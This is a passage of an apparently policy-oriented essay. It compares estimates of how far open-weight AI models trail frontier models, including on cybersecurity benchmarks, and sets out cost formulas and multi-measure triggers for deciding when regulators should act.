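The lag was longer on cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, on which GLM-5.3 led the open models in October with 160 points, between GPT-5.4's 157 from March and GPT-5.5's 162 from April. Some scores on this index come from only a few tests, but a small error would hardly change the lag here. The frontier rose from 157 to 165 between March and April, so GLM-5.3 would still match models from those two months if its true score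 were three points higher or lower. The same error could change the lag by several months when the frontier is nearly flat.

The figures of three months and six to seven months cover different subjects and different open models, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet available when Epoch AI made the cyber comparison. Epoch AI's general index offers a closer comparison. On that index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026, up from three months and 7 points in an earlier reading.

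### How government bodies choose

CAISI has built its own composite index with the simplest form of item response theory. The chance that a model solves a task is

P(success) = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's capability and δ the task's difficulty. Unlike the ECI, this equation has no separate slope for each test, so a given lead in capability improves the odds of success equally on every task. CAISI can fit it to individual tasks because it runs the tests itself. On its scale, 400 points multiply the odds by ten. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, each give or take about 28 points, so Opus should have about three times the odds of success on any task. If DeepSeek succeeds half the time, Opus should succeed about 76% of the time. The price of this clarity is the assumption that every task separates models equally sharply, which is unlikely to be quite true.

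CAISI also gives equal weight to each of five fields, so including three maths exams doesn't triple the influence of maths. It chose all the benchmarks before seeing the results, which prevents it from picking tests that favour one country.

CAISI keeps a separate composite for cybersecurity, and AISI uses two kinds of cyber test. One is a set of 70 short tasks graded by the expertise they require. The other is a set of simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. In the best-known simulation, the attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. The simulations also have no active defenders.

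The table collects the lags from all these sources.

| Measure | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December | 3 months |
| ECI (Epoch AI) | Average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, all fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | 8 months |
| CAISI, all fields | GLM-5.2, June | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2, June | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber | GLM-5.2, June | 4 to 7 months |
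| Cyber ECI (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3, October | 6 to 7 months |

Open models don't always trail further in cybersecurity than in general, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed less. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out before the large jumps in hacking ability that AISI saw in April. AISI warned that its result couldn't predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. Its range was shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models from most of 2025. Defenders should plan for the short end of the range. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so an open model with similar hacking skills might arrive in January 2027 if the lag is four months, or in April if it is seven.

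An official who sets export controls needs a comparison between countries instead. Amazon Ergo counts toward the gap between open and closed models but not the gap between China and the United States, while a closed Chinese model counts only toward the gap between the countries. Release dates also show only when the public got a model, and a laboratory may have had an equally good one in private for months.

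The International AI Safety Report, a broad synthesis of research for governments, relies on other people's measurements. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls METR's chart a key reference for the report and says this year's edition found AI advancing faster than researchers' ability to track it. CAISI and AISI have the advantage of running their own tests, and neither relies on a single number.

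### When starting early is worth the cost

Officials often have to decide before the measures agree. Suppose a dangerous ability is four doublings of the time horizon away, and a rule takes 18 months to enact. Models would have the ability in about 14 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and in 28 months if each takes seven. In the slow case, officials could wait ten months and still have the rule ready on time.

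| Decision | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | Rule is 4 months late | Rule is 10 months early |
| Start in ten months | Rule is 14 months late | Rule is on time |

Let E be the cost of having the rule ten months too early, and L the extra harm from going ten more months without it in the fast case. If p is the probability of the fast case, starting now has an expected cost of (1 − p)E and waiting has an expected cost of pL. The first four months of lateness occur either way, so they don't affect the choice. Starting now is better when pL is larger than (1 − p)E, which means

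p > E/(E + L)

If acting late is five times as bad as acting early, the official should start now when the probability of the fast case is above one in six. An official who finds the two doubling times equally believable would put that probability at about one in two, well above the threshold. More research into which doubling time is right would change the decision only if it lowered the probability below one in six.

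Opponents of early regulation can accept this formula and dispute the sizes of E and L. A rule written before anyone understands the technology may target the wrong thing, protect large companies from smaller rivals and be hard to repeal. If E is as large as L, the fast case must be more than 50% likely to justify early regulation, and if E is twice L, more than 67% likely. The formula therefore doesn't favour regulation in general, but it shows that disagreements that appear to be about charts are often about the sizes of E and L.

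Another objection is that the official could wait for better evidence. If three months of waiting would reveal the true pace with certainty, and the harm builds up evenly, the delay adds harm of 0.3L in the fast case and none in the slow one. With L still five times E, starting at once would then make sense only if the fast case were more than 40% likely. But real evidence is rarely that conclusive. In three months the horizon would grow by 0.8 doublings in the fast case and 0.4 in the slow one, while the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone spanned 3.7 doublings.

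Lawmakers can also make early action less burdensome by passing the law now and keeping its costly duties dormant until a named measure reaches a set level. If this cut E by four-fifths, L would be 25 times E, and a 4% chance of the fast case would be enough to justify starting. The measure and level that trigger the duties would then need to be well chosen.

### One trigger or several

A single official index is easy to explain and leaves little room for argument. But every developer would have a reason to train for it, and if it stopped tracking progress accurately, the policy would fail too. Using several measures offers some protection, though how much depends on how many must agree.

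Suppose three measures each have a 10% chance of a false alarm when progress hasn't sped up, and a 20% chance of missing a real acceleration. The table shows the results in two cases, one where their errors are independent and one where shared flaws make all three give the same answer half the time.

| Trigger | False alarm, independent | Missed, independent | False alarm, shared flaws | Missed, shared flaws |
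|---|---|---|---|---|
| One measure | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Any of three | 27% | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| Two of three | 3% | 10% | 6% | 15% |
| All three | 0.1% | 49% | 5% | 34% |

Requiring two of three measures to show an acceleration produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer real accelerations than relying on one measure, though shared flaws remove much of the benefit. Requiring all three almost eliminates false alarms when errors are independent, but misses nearly half of real accelerations. If a real acceleration has a 20% chance, requiring two of three leads to less expected harm than acting on any single alarm, until acting late is about ten times as harmful as acting early. Above that ratio, any single alarm should be enough.

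An official can use both rules by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. If one measure raises an alarm, the official could require companies to hand over more data and let in outside testers. If two do, the official could bring the costly duties into force. The ECI, METR's time horizons and a hidden test kept unchanged for years would be a reasonable set of measures. Using the ECI with a maths index built from the same benchmarks would count some evidence twice.

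A direct test for a specific catastrophic hazard should be enough by itself to justify action. Also requiring a high score on a composite index would exempt the specialised models that a regulator should worry about.

A panel of experts could instead weigh all the measures without a formula. Experts can spot a faulty test or a new skill that no index covers, but they can also keep finding reasons to wait, especially under pressure from companies. One compromise is to require the panel to meet after an alarm and publish its decision by a fixed date, so that it must explain publicly if it chooses not to act.

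### Why the rule should come before the data

Analysts can often get the answer they want by choosing the method after seeing the results. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace across reasonable methods, so a threshold of twice the old pace could have been met or missed on the same data. Lawmakers can prevent this by specifying in advance the edition of the index, who runs the tests, the baseline period and how to calculate the slope, much as CAISI did with its benchmarks.

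They also need to specify how to handle measurement error. Claude Opus 4.6 would have triggered a ten-hour rule based on METR's central estimate, but not one that required the whole confidence interval to exceed ten hours, because the interval started at five. When acting late does much more harm than acting early, requiring near certainty makes little sense, because the public then bears the whole burden of poor measurement.

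A fixed rule can go out of date as models become too capable for its tests. The law should therefore state in advance how to replace a test, and require testers to run both the old and new versions on the same models. It should also treat a result above a test's measurable range as exceeding every threshold within that range, so that the rule still covers models too capable for the test to measure.

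### Economic outcomes and resilience

Some people would give capability trends much less weight and watch AI's economic effects. Their case is strong when the decision is about the economy, because economic data reflect costs, habits and laws that may stop a capable model from having much effect. Prices and wages have their own measurement problems, but developers can't raise them by training on a test.

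The drawback is delay, since a business may take years to reorganise around AI and an attack that has never happened does not appear in the data. Even when harm has begun, the data can be ambiguous. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, discusses "Black October", a wave of critical software flaws disclosed in October 2026. A surge in disclosures could mean that attackers had better tools, or that defenders were finding and fixing flaws faster. Lambert's best guess is that defensive work had sped up, and he takes reports of strained emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. Losses from attacks and recovery times would be better indicators than the number of flaws.

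Advocates of resilience would spend less effort predicting when a danger will arrive and more preparing for it. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets this as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. If so, a hospital that keeps good backups and installs updates quickly benefits whether the next doubling takes four months or seven.

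The cost formula supports much of this view. Backups are useful even if AI progress stalls, so little is lost by acting too early, and even a low probability of the fast case justifies them. They also reduce the harm if a rule on AI models comes late. Officials can track resilience directly, for example by measuring how long users wait between when a security fix is published and when an update installs it. GLM-5.3 exploited this gap in Firefox.

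A government that builds resilience still needs capability measures. It can't strengthen every hospital, bank and power station at once, and which it should strengthen first depends partly on when each danger is expected. Some hazards also have no defence as cheap as a backup. Where preparation is slow or expensive, the official needs an estimate of how much time is left.
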